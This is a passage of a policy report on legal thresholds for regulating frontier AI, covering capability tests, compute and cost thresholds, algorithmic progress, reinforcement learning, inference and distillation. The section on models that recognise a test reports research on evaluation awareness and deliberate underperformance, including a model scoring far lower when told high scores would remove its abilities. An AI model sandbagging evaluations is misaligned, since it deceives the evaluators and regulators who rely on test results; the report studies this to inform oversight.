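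One remedy is to set the threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a safety margin. But the right size for the margin depends on the pace of progress, and recent estimates of that have been unreliable. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models have since surpassed the projections. A margin of one and a half doublings would last a year at the first rate but only about seven months at the second.

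Margins also burden legitimate users. OpenAI expected its safeguards for Astra to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work. This is also over-inclusion, but it delays users of a capable model rather than creating paperwork for the developer of a weak one.

### Models that recognise a test

Another worry is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. To do so, it would have to realise that it is being tested and have some reason to hide its ability. There is evidence for the first condition. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of humans. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in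 about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

The evidence for deliberate failure comes from more artificial experiments. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test. Some of the models first read a document explaining that a score above 50% would lead to training that removed their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% without this threat and 34% with it. Because the document gave the model a fairly explicit reason to fail, the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary tests.

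Still, a legal threshold has the same structure as the document in that experiment. If a high score leads to restrictions on a model, and the model learns this from its training data, the threshold creates any incentive that such a document can.

The problem affects only failures. A model can't pretend to break into Zero Energy, so the Astra results stand whether or not the models knew they were being tested. Testers can also try to recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning a model on a few good solutions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that this often worked on models trained to hide their abilities. Fine-tuning requires deeper access than simply using the model, and a regulator relying on a low score should insist on it.

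### Tests that wear out

Capability tests also become obsolete. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the flaws or their solutions had appeared in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The AI Security Institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it on their first attempt.

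Harder tests still exist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The labels evidently do not rank the tasks by how difficult they are for AI models, so legislators should not assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at the next. Whether a threshold covers a model also depends heavily on the choice of test. A threshold set at "solves an Elite task" would have excluded GPT-6 Astra in the same year that it earned a Critical rating and defeated the British government's hardest range.

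A benchmark is saturated when the best models all get nearly full marks. Saturation is a bigger problem for laws that define capability relative to the most advanced models, as the EU's does, than for laws that set a fixed score. A saturated test can't show which models match the most advanced. Under a fixed threshold, if a full score really means that a model can carry out a serious attack, the law should cover every model that gets one, however many do. Contamination is a problem for both kinds of law, since a model may pass by remembering answers.

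A legislature can reduce these problems by defining the dangerous ability in the statute and letting an expert agency choose the tests. Executive Order 14409 does roughly this for cyber capabilities, and it directs the departments to "maintain" the benchmarking process as well as develop it. However, changing the tests may also change which models qualify, and if the process is secret, developers won't know when this happens.

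### Who runs the test

OpenAI rated its own model, Astra, and did not simply choose the most convenient answer, since the rating delayed parts of the model's development and release. But a "Critical" rating is also publicity for a model's power, and a developer with less money or closer competitors might have judged the same evidence differently. If a rating brings legal duties, someone other than the developer should at least be able to check it.

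The Astra case suggests that independent testing is feasible. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. That would have fit easily within the 30 days the American order allows. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. Most of the expense is in building the test, and a government can spread that over many models. The institute plans to use Zero Energy on other companies' models too.

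Outside testers need the developer's cooperation, however. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of the public version therefore mostly measure the safeguards, and better safeguards make the underlying ability harder to see. The institute could measure that ability because it had a version without safeguards. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse to supply such a version, so a binding capability trigger would need a legal right of access. It would also need strict security for the testers, who would be handling the most dangerous version of the model.

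Views differ on which American agency should have this role. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that already evaluates AI models for the government. The order gives that institute only a supporting role. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks and can work with classified material. But a civilian agency could more easily explain its decisions to companies and the public, and could cover biological and other risks outside the NSA's expertise.

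Testing also has to continue after release, because developers keep updating models, and users find better tools and methods for them. Tests change too, so a model that failed one version might pass the next without having changed itself. The institute is already planning a version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which would correct the main flaw in its first results.

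Repeated testing is manageable for a handful of leading companies but not for every developer. Birch's model would probably exceed a sensible cyber threshold if the institute tested it, but a regulator has little reason to examine a small start-up with an unremarkable budget. If nobody tests the model before Birch publishes the weights, the first evidence of what it can do may come from an attack.

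## What do better algorithms and cheaper chips do to a fixed line?

A start-up like Birch can build a dangerous model cheaply because algorithms and chips keep improving, while a legal threshold of 10^26 operations or $100 million stays the same. How quickly the threshold becomes outdated depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than chip prices.

### How fast algorithms have improved

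The usual starting point for measuring algorithmic progress is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. An earlier study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months.

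Ho and colleagues could not observe efficiency directly, so they fitted a statistical model to published results and attributed to better methods any improvement that larger models and more data did not explain. This assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls that assumption clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he reports a colleague's argument that correcting it could make the estimated rate of efficiency improvement as much as nine times slower.

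Most later estimates are nevertheless higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also co-wrote, uses one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty, and predicts the model's score from the difference. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The main analysis gives a gain of 6 times a year, and alternative versions give 10 or 20.

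MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each capability level, it finds the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gives the 60-fold figure in the title. The method relies on very few models at each level, which can produce absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that single comparison over twelve months gives a 244-million-fold gain.

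Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) had cited estimates between 1.8 and 5.3, so further research has widened the range. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the progress people attribute to algorithms. The cause makes little difference to a compute threshold, because developers get more from each operation either way.

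The pace may also be rising. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the review, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping researchers. If so, rates estimated from older models may be too low for the next few years.

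### Larger gains at larger scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as one multiplier that applies to models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption experimentally. The researchers took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. The modern version was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after the researchers allowed for improvements they had not tested, the total was less than 100 times, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

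Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they increased the amount of compute. According to Ho, their results showed that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, about 10^22 operations, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. They attribute most of this gain to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The total is uncertain because the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, but the growth of the gain with compute may explain why small experiments and historical data disagree.

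Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. That would slow the spread of cheap copies of frontier models, though perhaps not by much at the sizes relevant to the law. Their small-scale results come from runs of around 10^16 operations, whereas a developer that is small compared with the frontier might still use 10^24, a hundred million times more.

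The experiments also show that measured efficiency gains depend on which older method is used as the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with a more recent standard Transformer. Effective compute therefore means little unless the baseline is stated.

Evidence from test scores is less reassuring about small models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but efficiency mattered much more below it. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. With small developers included,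 it fell by a factor of close to 8,000.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a network predicts text, mostly leaving aside improvements in data. The other study measured test scores, which developers can also raise with better data, fine-tuning and practice on similar questions. Test scores are closer to what a legislator cares about, since a dangerous ability is also an ability to do particular tasks, but some of the improvement may be skill at taking tests. A few specialised models may account for much of the 8,000-fold figure.

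Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same developer differ widely in efficiency. After they adjusted for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. This spread is wider than the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
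| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Least compute for each capability level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× as a forecast |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | Not given |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on one benchmark | About 3.5×, converted from 7.5× over the study period | Not given |
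| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including after the first run | 10× | 2× to 50× |

A later estimate, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, which is lower than any estimate in the table. Policy papers usually cite the middle of the range or all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60.

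### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). To calculate this, Epoch AI divides the peak computing power of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, much narrower than any interval for algorithmic progress.

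Chip price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A legislature that checked the cost of a 10^26 run in early 2024 might have seen little change, then seen the cost halve within about a year.

The 49% figure may understate how quickly the cost of reaching a legal operation count falls. Epoch AI weights each operation by its numerical precision, whereas the EU counts every operation equally. An H100 chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer who switches to 8-bit training can therefore reach 10^26 operations in about half the time and at half the cost, even though Epoch AI's measure shows no improvement.

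Costs also vary between developers. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that advantage comes from Epoch AI's method, which counts what Google pays its manufacturers for the TPU but what other companies pay Nvidia for the GB300, including Nvidia's profit.

Developers have spent more on training even as chips have become cheaper. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Both kinds of threshold are now small relative to the leading companies' operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $100 million a day, although the total includes serving customers as well as training.

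The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If a single training run could use all of it at 40% utilisation, the run would pass the EU threshold in under five hours and the American one in about two days.

### Four years of drift

Suppose that a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million in year 0, roughly the position in 2024. One law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and another at $100 million, so at first they cover the same models. Let *p* be the yearly growth factor for price-performance and *a* the one for algorithmic efficiency. After *t* years:

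- cost of reaching the FLOP threshold = $100 million ÷ p^t
- effective compute at the FLOP threshold = 10^26 × a^t
- effective compute at the dollar threshold = 10^26 × (p × a)^t
- compute needed for the year-0 capability = 10^26 ÷ a^t
- cost of the year-0 capability = $100 million ÷ (p × a)^t

The table below applies these formulas at three sets of rates. The first set uses round historical figures. The second uses Epoch AI's latest figure for chips and Ho's best guess for algorithms. The third uses the low end of Epoch AI's interval for chips and Gundlach's 1.6 times for algorithms.

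| After four years | p = 1.4, a = 3 | p = 1.49, a = 10 | p = 1.36, a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching 10^26 FLOP | $26 million | $20 million | $29 million |
| Effective compute at the FLOP threshold, relative to year 0 | 81× | 10,000× | 6.6× |
| Compute that $100 million buys | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Effective compute at the dollar threshold, relative to year 0 | 311× | 49,000× | 22× |
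| Compute needed for the year-0 capability | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost of the year-0 capability | $0.3 million | $2,000 | $4.5 million |

Cheaper chips add little uncertainty. After four years, reaching 10^26 operations costs between $20 million and $29 million in every column. The capability of a model at the threshold ranges from 6.6 to 10,000 times the original level, almost entirely because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving.

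The $2,000 figure is hard to believe. It assumes that a tenfold yearly gain continues for four years and applies equally to very small runs, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Prices for using models suggest a less extreme rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. That range is for running models rather than training them, but it lies between the combined yearly rates in the first two columns, 4.2 and 14.9.

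To see how much the size of a run could matter, suppose the gain is 81 times at 10^26 operations, as in the first column, but halves with every tenfold reduction in compute. The year-0 capability would then take 3.4 × 10^24 operations and cost about $0.9 million, nearly three times as much as in the table. The run would still be far below both thresholds.

A company that spends $30 million on its largest run every year gets 3 × 10^25 operations in year 0. At the first column's rates, it crosses the FLOP threshold after about three and a half years without increasing its budget. A company that spends $10 million a year takes almost seven. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore covers companies with smaller and smaller budgets each year, though this happens more slowly than the fall in chip prices might suggest.

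The dollar threshold never covers either company, even though by year 4 the $30 million run has 93 times the effective compute of the $100 million runs the law was originally meant to cover. A dollar threshold protects small firms by letting them build increasingly capable models without any duties.

Both thresholds eventually stop covering a given capability. For example, a capability might first appear in a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations and $500 million to train, five times each threshold. At the first column's rates, a developer could reproduce it below the FLOP threshold after 18 months and below the dollar threshold after 13. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a developer could reproduce it below the FLOP threshold after about eight months.

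One advantage of the dollar threshold is that it stays closer to the frontier. If the largest training run in year 0 is exactly at both thresholds, and the cost and compute of the largest run then grow at Epoch AI's rates, the largest run in year 4 costs about $15 billion and takes more than 6 × 10^28 operations. The dollar threshold is then 1/150 of that run's cost, while the FLOP threshold is 1/625 of its compute.

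A model at either threshold would be far more capable than any model from year 0 but far behind its contemporaries. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about 10 times a year, or 10,000 times over four years, compared with 81 and 311 for the two thresholds in the first column. Critics can therefore reasonably object both that a fixed threshold covers models well behind the frontier and that it misses models as capable as those the law was written for.

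### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the most recent from mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. Only nine of the estimates are high-precision. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

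Only two models on the list exceed 10^26. They are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The 33 models came from about a dozen developers. Most are well-known AI companies, but one is Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose model used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. By 2025, the lower threshold already reached companies that people don't usually associate with the frontier, though EU duties apply only to models offered in the EU.

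The number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 operations is projected to grow quickly. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's May 2025 report, 10 notable models were above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 with slower investment and 528 with very rapid investment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, but it projected that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest one would stay at around 15 a year.

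Epoch AI's median projection for 2025 was 10 models above 10^26, but so far only three or four are publicly known. Two are on Epoch AI's list, and Grok 4 is the clearest other case. GPT-5 is the possible fourth. It used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would put it almost exactly at the American threshold. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, because developers have become less willing to publish training details.

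But growth in the compute used for the largest training runs also seems to have paused. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, barely above Grok 3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less compute in its first training run than its predecessor did. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The fivefold yearly growth since 2020 is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to any particular year.

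What happened later in 2026 is less clear. If David Sacks's estimate is right, the leading models now use about 10^27 operations and the pause has ended. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that a laboratory with one million could train dozens of GPT-4-sized models at once. Developers could therefore easily meet the projection of 30 models by January 2027 with the chips they have, but the public record doesn't show whether they have done so.

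Critics see the projected growth as evidence that the threshold is failing. The Center for Data Innovation complains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that a threshold chosen to cover a handful of models is on course to cover a couple of hundred. Some of this concern is about workload, which depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models. A regulator can handle 200 models from 15 developers more easily than 200 models from 100 developers.

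With better algorithms, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. If the 2025 model was dangerous enough to regulate, the later one probably is too, unless society has become better at dealing with the danger. The count alone therefore doesn't support the larger concern, that most of the 200 models will be harmless.

### Does a danger matter less once it is cheap?

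Defenders of thresholds near the frontier argue that new dangers appear there first. In a joint essay, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind expect new capabilities to keep arising in the models with the largest compute budgets, even as compute becomes a worse measure of capability in general. Mertens and colleagues support this with their finding that scale explains most of the performance of the best models. A law meant as an early warning therefore loses little if it misses a model that has the same capabilities two years later but costs less to train.

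The delay between the original and the copies is also useful. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capability that closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Software companies can use the closed models during those months to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults about cyber incidents in June and September and found no detectable increase. This is mildly encouraging, but three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and infrastructure.

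The opposing argument is that a capability does the same harm no matter how much it cost to produce. *The Closing Window* argues that once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below a compute threshold, governments must lower it. It adds that such training will eventually be possible on small, unmonitored computing clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, regulating AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

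Falling costs can even increase the total risk, because more people acquire the capability. Suppose that each developer with a certain dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, through misuse, theft or carelessness. With three such developers, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 3%. With 100, it is about 63%. These figures are invented and assume that the developers' risks are independent, but they illustrate how a tolerable danger may become intolerable as more developers acquire the model. Later developers may also be more careless, especially if they fall below the threshold and have no legal duty to take precautions.

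Much therefore depends on whether defences improve faster than copies spread. For cyberattacks they may, at least at large companies that install updates promptly, but hospitals and water utilities often run old software for years. For biological weapons, the frontier argument looks much weaker. At the faster rates, a capability five times above the FLOP threshold slips below it in 8 to 18 months, which may not be enough warning because vaccines can take years to develop and stockpile.

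The laws address different risks. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. A cheap copy that can cause that much harm fits the definition as well as the original did, so a threshold that misses the copy fails by the bill's own standard. The EU's standard is relative, so a model can stop qualifying because others have overtaken it, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

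A FLOP threshold that fell fast enough to keep catching equally dangerous models would soon catch a great many harmless ones too. At the first column's rates, it would have to fall from 10^26 to about 10^24 within four years. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, and it knew less about small models than large ones. The concern about cheap copies is sound, but a regulator using a compute threshold low enough to catch them would spend most of its time on models that pose no such danger.

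## What happens when capability comes from reinforcement learning, inference or distillation?

Developers can add capability in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly. Reinforcement learning is part of training, so most laws count it, but it may add more capability per operation than the first training run. Inference happens after training, and no compute threshold includes it. Distillation gives a small model some of a large model's abilities, but laws mainly count the computation used to train the small model itself.

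### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The grader may be a simple program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code, or it may be a reward model, a separate AI model that developers train to judge answers. A rule that counts only operations on the final model leaves out the compute used to train the reward model.

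When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the first training run) accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. The turning point was OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compared o1's high-effort version with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, high effort |
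|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But o1 also used more computation on each question, so comparing it with GPT-4o measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer inference.

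DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar jump within a single training run. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. The estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark. If it is about right, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need a little over 2 × 10^25, so it would no longer meet the American definition of a frontier model.

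A compute threshold is least sensitive to reinforcement learning when there is little of it. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning may transform the model, but it raises total compute only from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, more than five times as much.

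Developers initially scaled up reinforcement learning quickly. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would have taken six to ten months to go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%. That fits Grok 4, released in July 2025, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

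Grok 4 also suggests that the returns diminish. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) writes that Grok 4's performance did not seem to have improved much despite roughly 10^26 operations of later training. He estimated elsewhere, from OpenAI's charts for o1, that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

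Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about that figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few data points. Better algorithms can also more than double the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an operation of reinforcement learning is worth more than one of pretraining well for the first reasoning models, but not for models that already use a lot of reinforcement learning.

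### How the split changed in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more than the one before. OpenAI could get better results by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model, and competition left it little time to work out how to do the same with a larger one. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model as GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from further training of that model.

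Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A test based on company spending would have captured this growth, while one based on the operations used to train GPT-5 would have shown a decline.

Anthropic published further evidence on December 4, 2026, in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares this loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

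| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3 on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index results came from different test configurations, so small differences in score mean little.

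*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues against relying on loss alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit on pretraining would also encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) would still accept a loss limit as one part of a wider scheme. A legal threshold that counts all training operations equally weakens the incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning, because moving compute between stages doesn't change the total. Developers would still gain by using their compute in the stage where it adds the most capability.

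Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The company clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). California's SB 53 therefore does not classify most of these models as frontier models, although Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold.

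Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP weakens David Sacks's estimate that the leading models use about 100 times the proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models used less than ten times that threshold. The estimate could still be right for the largest models, since the disclosure allows for exceptions such as Mythos and Fable. Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it proposed the lower threshold in June. But co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

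Reinforcement learning only partly explains these low totals. McCandlish credits better algorithms in general, and pretraining has also improved rapidly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Capability measures did not accelerate as much, and researchers disagree about why.

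Some developers now do more reinforcement learning than pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and Composer 1.5 almost certainly exceeds that cutoff.

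### More computation per answer

A finished model can use extra inference compute to write a longer chain of reasoning, make many attempts and select the best, or work through a long task with tools such as a web browser.

AlphaGo Zero shows how large the effect can be. Without searching through possible moves, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above the best humans, whose ratings are in the low 3,000s. Both versions had the same training compute.

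The gains for language models are smaller but still large. According to Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's chart, o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. At the upper part of that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference.

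Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and developers then need better methods. Extra attempts help most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. They are therefore probably a bigger concern for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, than for biological weapons, where checking a plan may require a laboratory.

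The amount of inference needed for a given result also falls. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of the result fell only threefold in those eight months. That rate, about fivefold a year, matches the earlier estimates of falling prices, but Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate such trends.

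### One model at two budgets

Suppose that Birch, the hypothetical start-up whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, releases a version with 200 billion active parameters, and that a government sets a capability threshold at solving 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The success rates below come from o1's results on AIME, and the token price is an assumption. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter.

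| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Operations per task | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Cost per task, at $5 per million tokens | $0.05 | $5 |
| Tasks solved | 20% | 80% |
| Result under the capability threshold | Not covered | Covered |
| Training compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the success rate rises steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens, the model crosses the threshold at 100,000 tokens per task, which cost 50 cents. A regulator that tested it with 10,000 tokens per task would conclude that it was safe, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run it with 100,000.

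The choice of budget does not affect whether a model crosses a training threshold. At either budget, Birch's model is below the American threshold and above the EU's, and its training cost and Birch's revenue are the same. The capability test can detect the danger, but only if the testers use a budget that a serious attacker could afford.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not help. Attempting 1,000 tasks at the larger budget costs about $5,000 and takes 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/50,000 of the training compute. The legal total would double only after users had run 50 million tasks, most of which might be harmless.

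### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer may train the student on text that the teacher wrote, including its reasoning, or train it to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that came next, because they show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the student can learn more from each training operation.

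DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's measured capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Distillation is now routine; Meta, for instance, used its very large Llama 4 Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models. Companies have a good commercial reason to distill, since small models are faster and cheaper to run.

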